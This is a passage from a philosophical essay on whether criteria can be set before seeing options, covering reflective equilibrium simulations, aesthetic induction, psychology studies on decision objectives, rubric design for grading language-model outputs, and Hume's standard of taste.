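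Wide reflective equilibrium allows a better reply. The man probably has a theory behind his principle, such as that women are bad at judging political questions, and he can check it against evidence from New Zealand, where women had been voting since 1893. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, adds that a background theory gives a principle extra support only if the theory has grounds of its own. If the man's only reason for thinking women are bad judges is his conviction that they should not vote, the theory gives his principle no extra support.

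A person's less confident judgements may also help. Rawls suggested discarding judgements made with hesitation, but the encyclopedia describes someone with far-right views who still feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If she discards whatever she is unsure of, she may lose the beliefs that could have corrected her other views.

All these replies depend on the person having evidence or beliefs that count against the prejudice, as most people probably do. But if someone doesn't, or explains away every fact that might trouble him, more reflection will only make the prejudice more coherent. Agreement between principles and judgements is therefore weak evidence that either is true, unless we have some independent reason to trust at least a few of the judgements. Similarly, if the artist spends months looking at pictures that her formula rates highly, she may come to like them, and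 her agreement with the formula will not show that it was any good.

### Do different people end up in the same place?

Another old objection is that people who start from different judgements will reach different equilibria. Peter Singer raised it against Rawls in 1974. Other critics have added that even people with the same judgements may diverge if they resolve conflicts in a different order. For a long time both sides relied mostly on intuition, because nobody had said exactly how the adjustments work.

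Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote rules that a computer can follow. A simulated person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles. The program gives each combination a score:

Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. *Account* is higher the more closely the commitments match what the theory implies. *Systematicity* is higher if a theory with few principles implies a lot. *Faithfulness* falls as the person drops or reverses her initial commitments. The program picks the theory that scores best with her commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

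Freivogel ran the trolley example with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. A theory that simply listed the three judgements would have matched them well but needed three principles. The program selected the single principle that a person must let the five die, and reversed the judgement about the switch. With more weight on account and less on systematicity, it could have kept all three judgements.

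The process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. But it may stop at a combination where only changing the theory and the commitments together would raise the score. Beisbart and colleagues therefore checked how often it reached a *full equilibrium*, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. They used a network of seven sentences, some of which implied or contradicted others. In 500 runs with random initial commitments, 95% reached the highest possible score and about 71% ended in full equilibrium. In another 500 runs they varied the weights instead, and about 57% ended in full equilibrium.

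Wider tests gave much lower figures. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants on many random networks with a broad range of weights. Some variants could change only one sentence at a time, and some penalised mismatches differently. In the chapter *Full RE States*, they report that only 9% of the original model's end points were full equilibria, compared with between 5% and 24% for the variants. One variant reached 48% when they counted every path that led to an end point. The results for consistency were better. According to the report's *Summary*, all four models usually ended with consistent commitments and often removed initial contradictions.

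The weights made a great difference, and some combinations did far better than average. But somebody has to choose the weights, and they are themselves a standard for judging combinations of principles and judgements. One option Beisbart and colleagues discuss is to pick the weights that give the most plausible results, which would again mean trusting examples first.

Freivogel used the model to test whether people converge. He generated 13,000 random networks and gave each one two random sets of initial commitments, making 26,000 starting points. He had picked weights that often led to full equilibrium, and 13,621 of the starting points reached at least one. Of these, 10,440, or 77%, could reach only one. The rest could reach several, because the program breaks ties at random. In 2,444 networks, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and it was the same one for both in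 648 cases, or 27%. So a person who follows the rules can often reach only one equilibrium, but two people who start with different commitments will usually reach different ones.

They may still come closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could all be true together rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, so they couldn't be compatible with any other set. Part of the increase comes from removing those contradictions, which makes agreement possible without moving anyone towards anyone else's view. When Freivogel measured similarity sentence by sentence, he found a smaller increase.

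He also tested the charge that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 networks, he tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. In a typical network, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. The method therefore rules out most combinations of beliefs but no single belief, because in every network each sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another.

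*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) presents a different model, in which people meet cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A person's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When her intuition about a new case conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, change the typical case, change the limit or put off the decision. In the model, everyone always reaches an equilibrium. But when ten simulated people started with different rules, they ended in close to ten different equilibria.

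Even people who started with the same rule tended to drift apart, and having more intuitions made this worse, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They stayed close only when they also considered the cases in the same order, favoured the same way of resolving conflicts and agreed on which features mattered most. Unlike Rawls's method, the model doesn't let anyone reconsider a case after classifying it. Real people might undo some of the early choices that drove the people in the model apart.

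People don't talk to each other in either model. Defenders of reflective equilibrium point out that someone who learns that others have reached a different conclusion has a new reason to reconsider, so her equilibrium may not last. Freivogel accepts that the method can justify more than one view. That seems harmless when two artists want different pictures and each ends up with a formula that suits her, but it is much more worrying when two engineers, using different standards, disagree about whether a bridge will stand.

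The simulations also do not address the worry about prejudice. Freivogel's random networks contain letters in place of real sentences, and the program uses only the logical relations between them. It would give the same results if every letter stood for a prejudice.

### Learning what to find beautiful

Scientists may acquire their standard of beauty for theories from cases, without deciding to. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argued that they come to see beauty in the features that past successful theories shared. He called this *aesthetic induction*. If theories with a certain kind of symmetry keep making good predictions, scientists give that symmetry more weight when they judge new theories. If such theories begin to fail, the weight slowly declines.

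This would give scientists what the artist wants, a way to judge a new object before its merits are known. They don't need to know in advance which features matter, because they can learn from observation which old theories worked. McAllister quotes the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose as saying that the more attractive of two ideas often turns out to be the true one.

Aesthetic induction also explains why taste can lag behind the evidence. For centuries, astronomers had built their models of the heavens out of circular motions, with fairly good results. The elliptical orbits Johannes Kepler published in 1609 fitted the observations of Mars better, but Galileo kept treating the planets' orbits as circular. On McAllister's account, a scientific revolution happens when scientists accept a successful theory that offends their taste, and their taste later adapts to it.

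The main objection is that a feature can be common among successful theories without contributing to their success. Scientists are more likely to propose, test and defend theories they find beautiful. If they mostly try symmetrical theories, most of the successful ones will be symmetrical, whether or not symmetry helps. They may also grow fond of whatever they see often.

Stuart's *The Future Won't Be Pretty* offers evidence from experiments that computers have designed. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues spent weeks looking for a way to produce a certain complex quantum state. They then wrote a program, MELVIN, which found one by combining optical components at random and testing the results. Another physicist, Aephraim Steinberg, called the finished experiment "gorgeous", but told Stuart that the computer's part of it was probably less elegant than many simple human designs. Steinberg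 also described a control pulse for atoms that a computer had optimised. It looked like a messy version of one his own group had designed, yet it worked better in simulations, and nobody knew why.

These few examples show that an ugly design can be good, but they can't show that beauty is useless as a guide, and they are experiments rather than theories. Steinberg suggested why there may be many more good but ugly designs. People tend to find elegant solutions themselves, so the problems they give to a computer are often those without one. If he is right, scientists have learned their taste from the solutions that were easiest for people to find, and that taste may be least reliable on the problems where they most need help.

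## Do people know their criteria before they see the options?

Suppose the artist sets both formulas aside and writes down what she wants before the program draws anything: strong contrast, curved lines and no large empty areas. The program then draws a picture that is almost empty, and she likes it more than any of the others. She may have learned something about her taste, or she may like the picture for some passing reason and now rewrite her criteria to suit it. Psychologists have found that people who list their criteria in advance miss many that matter to them, and that people who wait until they have seen the options tend to adopt criteria that favour the one they already like.

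### What people forget to list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked how well people can say what they want from an important decision. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant to them. Someone looking for a flat might write down the rent, the size and the journey to work, and forget about noise until a friend mentions it. Participants rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had thought of themselves, and *Generating Objectives* reports the same result from a case study of strategic decisions at a technology firm.

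These figures may overstate how much people forget. A person who is asked whether noise matters to her will probably say yes, even if she would not pay more for a quiet flat. The evidence would be stronger if people who overlooked an objective later regretted their choices.

In a second paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney looked for the causes. They found that people do not think broadly enough about the kinds of objective that might matter, or deeply enough about each kind. In three experiments, they tried several remedies. They gave people sample objectives, sorted objectives into categories, or challenged people to do better, sometimes with a warning that they had missed something important. Category names and a challenge with a warning both led people to list more objectives, and the extra ones were no worse. The other remedies helped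 less.

So people can find some of their missing criteria without looking at any options. The flat-hunter may remember that noise matters to her if someone asks her to think about money, health and neighbours in turn. The artist could go through colour, line, texture and composition before she starts the program.

### How the options change the criteria

Some criteria are of little use until a person has something to compare. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

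Hsee's explanation is that hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A buyer who said beforehand that she cared most about the number of entries would have been right. She knew the criterion but could not judge whether a given number was good or bad without knowing how dictionaries vary. Seeing a second dictionary, whether or not it was a good one, gave her some idea of that.

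In a related study, Hsee found that people who considered only one of two gifts thought a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments with people from dozens of countries, and this result was among those that replicated.

Comparing options does not always improve a judgement, though. A buyer who sees two televisions side by side in a shop may pay extra for slightly deeper blacks, a difference she will never notice at home with only one television.

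Comparing options can also change how much a person thinks each criterion matters. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, had people rate features of a job, such as the salary and the commute, and then consider two job offers. As people came to prefer one offer, they rated its strengths more highly and cared less about its weaknesses. This shift began before they had committed to a choice. If someone consults her criteria at that stage, they will support the job she is leaning towards, partly because her leaning has already changed them.

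Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, showed that choosing criteria after seeing the options can lead to unfair decisions. They asked participants to assess applicants for police chief, some with experience on the streets and others with formal education, and varied the applicant's sex. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the man had, rather than claim that the men were better qualified. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

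That result depended on participants wanting a man for the job. People may be less inclined to want one now than in 2005, so a repeat of the experiment could show no discrimination, or discrimination against men. Either result would be evidence about attitudes to police chiefs, and people might still adjust their criteria to suit candidates they favour for other reasons.

### Grading the output of language models

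Companies that build products on language models have to decide whether thousands of outputs are good enough. They usually write criteria and apply them with either a short program or a *judge model*, a language model that scores other models' outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners do this. A model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks for these answers. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, had them mark some answers good or bad, and chose the checks that best matched those marks.

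The practitioners kept changing their criteria as they graded outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change those criteria. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One who chose criteria before grading any outputs said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 first.

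Some of this drift was clearly learning. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," a participant said. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags, but one practitioner noticed that it sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable because the rule did not settle it. One practitioner wanted "Nike" left out, while another wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character, so its results matched the second practitioner's marks but not the first's.

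Other changes are harder to defend. Two practitioners first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. When the model often failed to do this, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns. Perhaps they realised that an occasional ordinary noun did no harm, but they may simply have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. Drift can also make people distrust a sound judgement. One practitioner twice marked an answer as bad without thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

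Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, and compare the practitioners to court judges, who keep meeting cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Their evidence cannot establish this, because they observed nine volunteers for less than an hour, most of them on the same task. It does show that experienced people can start grading with criteria they soon want to change.

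Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* whether people who change their criteria after seeing the options are learning or *overfitting*, meaning fitting their criteria too closely to the examples at hand. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read answers to each request from three language models and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same task.

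The dietitians wrote detailed criteria before they saw any answers. One required that any breakfast cereal the model recommended have less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre. After seeing the answers, they added criteria, some of which corrected mistakes they had not foreseen. For example, when an answer recommended the paleo diet, a dietitian added that answers should not include it.

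But the answers also directed their attention. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. The criteria they added or revised afterwards included an average of 0.6 about follow-up questions and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Experts, clients and models all began to include features they had just seen, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The models did this most, as their new criteria described what was in the answers and never what was missing. For example, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next one, while a language model given the same answers added a criterion favouring a breakdown of the next steps.

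Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was overfitting, and they did not test whether any group's criteria led to better grading. A follow-up study could show the same people a new batch of answers, written by different models, and ask which they prefer overall. If the revised criteria predict those preferences better than the original criteria do, people learned something general from the first batch. A stronger test would ask other people with the same needs who never saw the first batch, since reading it may have changed the first group's preferences as well as their criteria.

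People can also make criteria and verdicts agree without improving either. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) observed 15 practitioners use judge models in 131 evaluations. When the practitioners disagreed with a judge, they made their criteria more specific or more general, changed their own verdicts, or switched to a different judge model. Revising criteria and verdicts is familiar from reflective equilibrium. Switching judges is more dubious, because someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that agrees with her. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples to keep them from writing criteria that suit only one kind of case.

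### Writing a rubric with attempts in view

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an output. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give an invented example of what a rubric's writer can miss. A user wants a Total column added to one sheet of a workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. A sensible rubric would require a Total column, correct totals and no modifications to other sheets. One attempt enters a formula in each row, while another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both get full marks, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as somebody changes a sales figure. A third attempt enters the formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and it is unclear from the rubric whether this counts as modifying the sheet. Both gaps in the rubric are easy to see once the attempts are side by side.

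RubricCraft uses language models to look for such gaps automatically. It collects attempts at a task, grades them against a draft rubric, and looks for criteria that good attempts fail or that a judge cannot apply reliably, and for differences between attempts that no criterion covers. It then repairs the rubric and grades again.

Hasanbeig and colleagues compared RubricCraft's rubrics with rubrics that a model had written from only the task and the original workbook. Three strong models each attempted 259 business spreadsheet tasks, and the same judge model applied both kinds of rubric. The researchers called an attempt wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that were supposed to change matched the expected result in a reference workbook. The judge passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong attempts with RubricCraft's rubrics and 42.6% with the others. Of the 190 attempts that the benchmark's own checker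 accepted, the judge failed none with RubricCraft's rubrics and 2.6% with the others.

The comparison is weaker evidence for writing criteria after seeing attempts than it appears, because there were two other differences. The model that wrote RubricCraft's rubrics was shown how the reference workbook differed from the original, and this included a good part of the answer key that Hasanbeig and colleagues then used to assess the rubrics. It was also given carefully designed instructions, while the other model was given only a one-line request for a rubric.

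A further test separated some of these influences. The judge graded GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 242 tasks three times with each of four kinds of rubric. 105 of the attempts were wrong.

| Rubric | Wrong attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the task alone | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft, before any repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft, repaired with one model's attempt | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired with attempts by three models | 40.6% |

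Nearly all the improvement came before any repair. Repair using a single model's attempt made no real difference, and Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to how RubricCraft writes its first draft and to its access to the reference. The models had saved their workbooks without the calculated values. When the judge received copies with those values filled in, it also passed about a third fewer of the wrong attempts with RubricCraft's rubrics.

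After rubrics were repaired using three models' attempts, the judge passed more attempts counted as wrong, meaning that they differed from the reference. This is not clear evidence that the repairs did harm, because some of the references were wrong, and the figures in the table count it against a repaired rubric when it rightly departs from a mistaken reference. Attempts by three models led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. Language models reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four made no difference and four made it worse. They also found a mistake in the reference for 11 of the 19 tasks.

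In some of the four bad repairs, the rubric came to accept a mistake that all three models had made. The practitioners who stopped requiring every entity to be a proper noun ran the same risk. When three models agree with each other and disagree with the reference, the reference may be wrong or the models may share a mistake, and somebody has to look at the cells to find out. The audit suggests that varied attempts improve a rubric more often than they corrupt it, but it covers only 19 repairs, and RubricCraft had checked those repairs against the same attempts that prompted them.

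Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, avoid that last problem by building a rubric with one set of answers and testing it on another. Their method relies on knowing which of two models is generally stronger. For each criterion c it calculates

e(c) = (share of the stronger model's answers that pass) − (share of the weaker model's answers that pass)

If four of the stronger model's five answers pass the criterion and one of the weaker model's three does, e(c), the difference in pass rates, is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and the criterion seems to favour good answers. The method drops a criterion if e(c) is below −0.10. It also has a model write an answer that meets every criterion, and asks another model, which has not seen the rubric, what the answer lacks. Any important omission becomes a new criterion.

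Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics to rank new answers. The rankings agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% better than rankings from the best rival automatic method did. So criteria that a system revises after seeing some answers can carry over to others. But the method assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in the respect that matters. If stronger models tend to ramble, it could discard a good criterion that asks for brevity.

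### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric can also go out of date because the outputs have improved. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write video scripts. For each request, the model wrote eight scripts and a judge model scored them against a rubric. Training then made the scripts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. Once all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on training.

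RARE replaces such criteria, up to three at a time. A model compares the eight scripts and writes new criteria for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric does not cover. The judge then rescores the scripts. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything requested, and the new criterion was whether the plot made sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left its supernatural events unexplained.

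Tian and colleagues assessed the trained models on 596 new requests with twelve criteria that never changed. The model scored 63.7 out of 100 before training, 72.0 after training with a fixed rubric for each request, 74.0 when the replacement criteria asked for good qualities, and 75.8 when they targeted flaws in the scripts. The model that wrote the replacement criteria also did the final scoring, so it may have favoured scripts that suited its own preferences. But a model from another company preferred the same scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science also compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which rubric each script came from. The majority preferred the script from the revised rubric in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in nine.

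Revising a rubric did not always help. Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods that change criteria during training, and both did slightly worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics. The designers of those methods might have got better results, but the comparison suggests that success depends a lot on which criteria a method changes.

RARE may replace a criterion that every script satisfies, but it always keeps one that every script fails, since that may be a requirement the model has yet to meet. This rule would have prevented the practitioners grading tweets from relaxing their criterion just because the model kept breaking it.

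Dropping criteria that everything satisfies is risky, because the model may stop meeting a requirement once it is no longer rewarded for doing so, though Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the old criteria. Dropping them would be a mistake when deciding whether to accept a piece of work. Even if every attempt at a spreadsheet so far has left the other sheets unchanged, the user still needs to reject the first one that doesn't.

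### When to look first

People have the most to gain from looking at the options before setting criteria when they don't know how the options vary, or haven't noticed that a rule is ambiguous. They need varied options more than good ones. A spreadsheet with pasted totals is worse than one with formulas, but a person has to see both to notice the missing criterion. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that a set of uniformly strong attempts is nearly as uninformative as a set of uniformly weak ones. This matters for the circularity described at the start, because a person can improve her criteria by looking at options without having found the best ones, or even any she would accept.

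Fixing the criteria first is safer when a person is likely to have a favourite for reasons that should not count, as in hiring, or when everyone being judged is entitled to the same treatment. Experts also have good reason to write their criteria down first. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that the dietitians and teachers do this, then review them carefully once there are answers to read.

People can often learn from examples and still settle their criteria in advance, if the examples are different from the options they will judge. A hiring committee can read last year's applications, argue about what they show, and settle its criteria before opening this year's. If an applicant then has a valuable qualification that nobody had thought of, the committee can add it to the list, but it should reassess every applicant under the new list, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme halfway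 through a pile of essays. It should also be able to justify the change by what the job requires, with a reason that would apply equally to an applicant it disliked.

Similarly, the artist can look through a few hundred old pictures, write down what she likes about them, and choose the formula that fits best before the overnight search begins. The almost empty picture is a good reason to reconsider her rule against empty areas. Before dropping the rule, she could ask the program for a dozen other mostly empty pictures and see whether she likes those too.

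## Can someone recognise good taste before having it?

The artist could let someone with better taste choose the formula, so that she doesn't need to know which pictures are good. But she would need to know whose taste to trust, and the obvious way to find out is to see who likes the good pictures, which requires knowing which pictures are good. David Hume faced this problem in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) when he tried to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's.

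Hume held that beauty is a feeling that objects produce in people, not a quality of the objects themselves, so a liking cannot be false in the way that a belief about the height of a mountain can. He also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. To reconcile these views, he defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, freedom from prejudice, practice, experience of comparing works, and a quality he called delicacy. Such people are rare, and Hume himself asks where they are "to be found".

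In 1967 the philosopher Peter Kivy set out the apparent circle in three steps, which Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes. In other words:

1. Good works are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the people with the five marks.
3. The people with the five marks are the ones who approve good works.

One reply is that the circle affects only how people find the judges. Their verdicts might settle what is beautiful even if nobody could tell who they were. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless and that nobody would have reason to think it existed.

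Kivy's own defence was to challenge the third step. If people can check for the marks in some other way, they don't need to know which works are good:

- *Good sense.* A judge has to follow a plot or an argument and see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Anyone can test this with questions that have nothing to do with beauty, such as why a character lied.
- *Freedom from prejudice.* A judge has to set aside friendship, envy and the habits of her own time and country. A tester can hide the artist's name and see whether her verdict changes.
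- *Practice.* A judge needs long experience of the kind of art in question, and has to look at an important work more than once.
- *Comparison.* A judge needs to have compared works of different kinds and quality.
- *Delicacy.* A judge has to notice and respond to small merits and faults that other people miss.

Kivy thought that only practice and comparison depend on knowing which works are good. Windsor thinks that even these do not, because a critic who had seen only masterpieces would be a poor judge of how bad a bad painting is. She needs to have seen a large and varied collection, and anyone can check whether she has.

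*Contra Everyone On Taste*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a strict hypothetical test for restaurant critics. Assistants bring a critic unlabelled dishes from dozens of restaurants, and she unknowingly tries each dish several times. If her ratings of the same dish are no more alike than her ratings of different dishes, nobody should listen to her. The test can expose a bad critic without anyone knowing which dishes are good, but it cannot show that a critic is good, since someone who always prefers the saltier dish will pass. Hiding the source of a work can also hide context that matters. A reader who knows nothing about Soviet history will miss much of *Animal Farm*, and Hume wanted the judge of an old speech to imagine herself in its original audience.

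### The key in the cask

Delicacy is the hardest mark to check. Hume explains it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask that everyone expects to be excellent. Both say the wine is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at them both, but when they empty the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

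Nobody needed to know which wines are good in order to learn that these two men could taste what others could not. A host could repeat the test by dropping a key into one of two identical casks. The artist could run a similar test by slightly moving one line in a picture and seeing who notices.

But the key proves only that the wine contained iron and leather. As Windsor points out, it does not show that they made the wine worse, and a drinker might have noticed the leather and liked it. A judge of art has to feel the right way about what she notices, and for Hume only human feeling can make a response right. Kivy suggested looking for people who are emotionally sensitive in general, because Hume thought they resemble people of delicate taste. But someone who cries easily at bad news may not notice a clumsy line of verse. Windsor replies to Kivy that Hume recommended cultivating taste as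 a consolation for people who feel the events of life too strongly, which would be odd advice if they already had good taste.

Hume's own substitute for the key is a set of general rules, drawn from works that have pleased people for a very long time. He describes how a good critic could use one to win over a bad critic:

1. She states a rule, for example that figures in a realistic painting should have believable proportions.
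2. She shows him paintings that break the rule badly, and he agrees, by his own taste, that this spoils them.
3. She points out a smaller breach, which he had missed, in the painting they are arguing about.
4. He concludes that she notices faults that he does not.

Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which a disciple stretches out both arms and the hand farther from the viewer is too large. Suppose a visitor to the gallery has never noticed this, but agrees when his companion points it out. He then has some reason to trust her about the next painting, and more if the same thing happens several times.

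A person can recognise better taste than his own if he has enough taste to see the point once someone shows him. This is similar to Fine's answer to Meno and to the example of the two primes, which are easy to check once someone supplies them.

The visitor may be agreeing only because his companion sounds confident. She could test this by mixing a few invented faults with the real ones. If he agrees with all of them, his agreement doesn't show that he can see the real ones. The rules also have exceptions. An enormous hand, for example, is not a fault in a cubist picture. And some people will never see the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* quotes a remark from another of Hume's essays, that nobody can convince a man unused to Italian music that a Scottish tune is not better.

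Kivy raised a different problem, that the marks of a good judge are themselves a standard. Calling someone's sense "good" praises it as well as describing it, so somebody has to decide which qualities a judge of art ought to have. Hume thought everyone would agree on his five, but Windsor doubts it. People may best appreciate some kinds of dance music when they are drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them at length. Windsor suggests that each kind of art may have its own community of admirers and its own marks of a good judge. This makes Hume's view more plausible, but it leaves the artist to decide which community her pictures belong to.

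### Works that last

Hume's rules are only as good as the works they are drawn from, and he relies on the test of time to pick out those works. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. A bad poet may become fashionable because he has powerful friends, but his reputation will fade among foreigners and later generations, who have no reason to flatter him. Windsor argues that this test breaks the circle because it depends on the approval of readers in general, so nobody has to identify the true judges first.

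Hume's test of lasting and general approval is slow, and it can give the wrong answer for a long time. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth, when the critic Roberto Longhi championed him. Someone applying the test in 1850 would have dismissed him. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter if a critic starts the revival, as long as lasting and general approval follows. But Hume never says how many countries or centuries are enough, and the artist cannot wait two hundred years to choose a formula. She can judge new works by rules drawn from old ones, but she then runs the same risk as scientists who judge new theories by the beauty of old ones.

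Another worry is that people may like famous works because they see them so often. The psychologist James Cutting tested this in 2003 with French Impressionist paintings. He estimated how familiar each painting was by counting its reproductions in the books of Cornell University's library, and found that adults, but not children, tended to prefer the paintings that appeared more often. He also briefly showed students slides of paintings during a psychology course, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. By the end, these students chose the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen the slides, according to a 2013 post on Oxford University Press's blog by philosophers who challenged Cutting's conclusion. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a great deal about which works become classics. A painting that reaches a museum by luck may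 get into the books, become familiar, and stay in the books because people like it.

However, Cutting's paintings may all have been good, in which case the students may have come to like the lesser-known ones by gradually noticing their merits. Margaret Moore suggested this explanation in an interview with The Daily Beacon, the University of Tennessee's student newspaper. Bad paintings can help separate the two explanations, because people should come to like them more with exposure if familiarity is the cause, but less if they are noticing the paintings' quality.

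Moore, Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan and Matthew Kieran therefore repeated the experiment, showing 57 students paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work was popular with buyers but despised by critics. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, the students liked Kinkade's paintings less after exposure and Millais's more.

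This counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they see most. It is weaker evidence that the students were responding to quality, because the study used only one bad painter and one good one, and any other difference between them could explain the result. If Kinkade's pictures are more alike than Millais's, for example, the students may have got bored with them. Some students may also have known Kinkade's reputation, or guessed what their lecturers thought of him.

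The researchers also had to judge Kinkade's art before they started, and they relied largely on his reputation. Moore told The Daily Beacon that people might ask how anyone knows Kinkade's art is bad, and answered that quality is one explanation of why students responded to it differently. That is reasonable, but it uses the experiment's result to support the assumption behind it. According to the paper's summary, quoted by Improbable Research, mere exposure to bad art "makes people like it less". Meskin's more cautious claim in *Bad Art*, that exposure "may decrease" their liking, fits the evidence better.

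The artist could still use a version of this test. She could hang ten pictures chosen using each formula on her wall for a month and see how her liking changes. Hume remarks that showy beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. If she comes to like a set less, that is evidence against the formula used to choose it, but a growing liking is harder to interpret because Cutting's explanation may apply as well as Moore's.

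### Why care what the judges like?

Suppose the artist finds the true judges, and they prefer pictures she doesn't enjoy. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that this is the real problem with Hume's account. Even if people can identify the true judges, the account must still explain why someone who is happy with her own favourites should care what the judges like.

Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, summarises Levinson's answer, which starts with the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. Ideal critics, his name for Hume's judges, are people whose taste lets them appreciate those masterpieces fully. A work's value lies in its capacity to give such people rewarding experiences, so their preferences indicate the value of works too new to have stood the test. An ordinary person has a reason to care what these critics prefer, because they enjoy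 beauty that she is missing and could learn to enjoy.

It is not obvious who fully appreciates a masterpiece, because almost everyone claims to admire the famous works. Windsor points out that everyone in Sancho's story liked the wine. The two kinsmen stood out because they could say what was wrong with it.

Cultivating taste also takes away some pleasures. Hume says that people who know the best works find inferior ones painful, though he doesn't treat this as an objection. A reader who learns to love Milton may stop enjoying the ballads that used to delight her, so the pleasures she loses should be subtracted from those she gains. The critics' preference for Milton doesn't show that they enjoy reading more than she did before.

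Levinson himself worried that the ideal critics would all have the same taste, so that anyone who became one would lose part of her personality. He replied that they could still choose differently among works they considered equally good, and that each would have a different history and different experiences of the same works. Riggle finds these replies weak. A person's history may have caused her taste, but it is not part of her taste. And if the critics love all the same works for the same reasons, their experiences will probably be much alike. But Riggle doubts that the worry counts against the ideal. Someone may have a practical reason to believe something false, but this doesn't show that beliefs should aim at anything other than truth. Similarly, the artist may have good reasons, unrelated to beauty, to keep her own taste.

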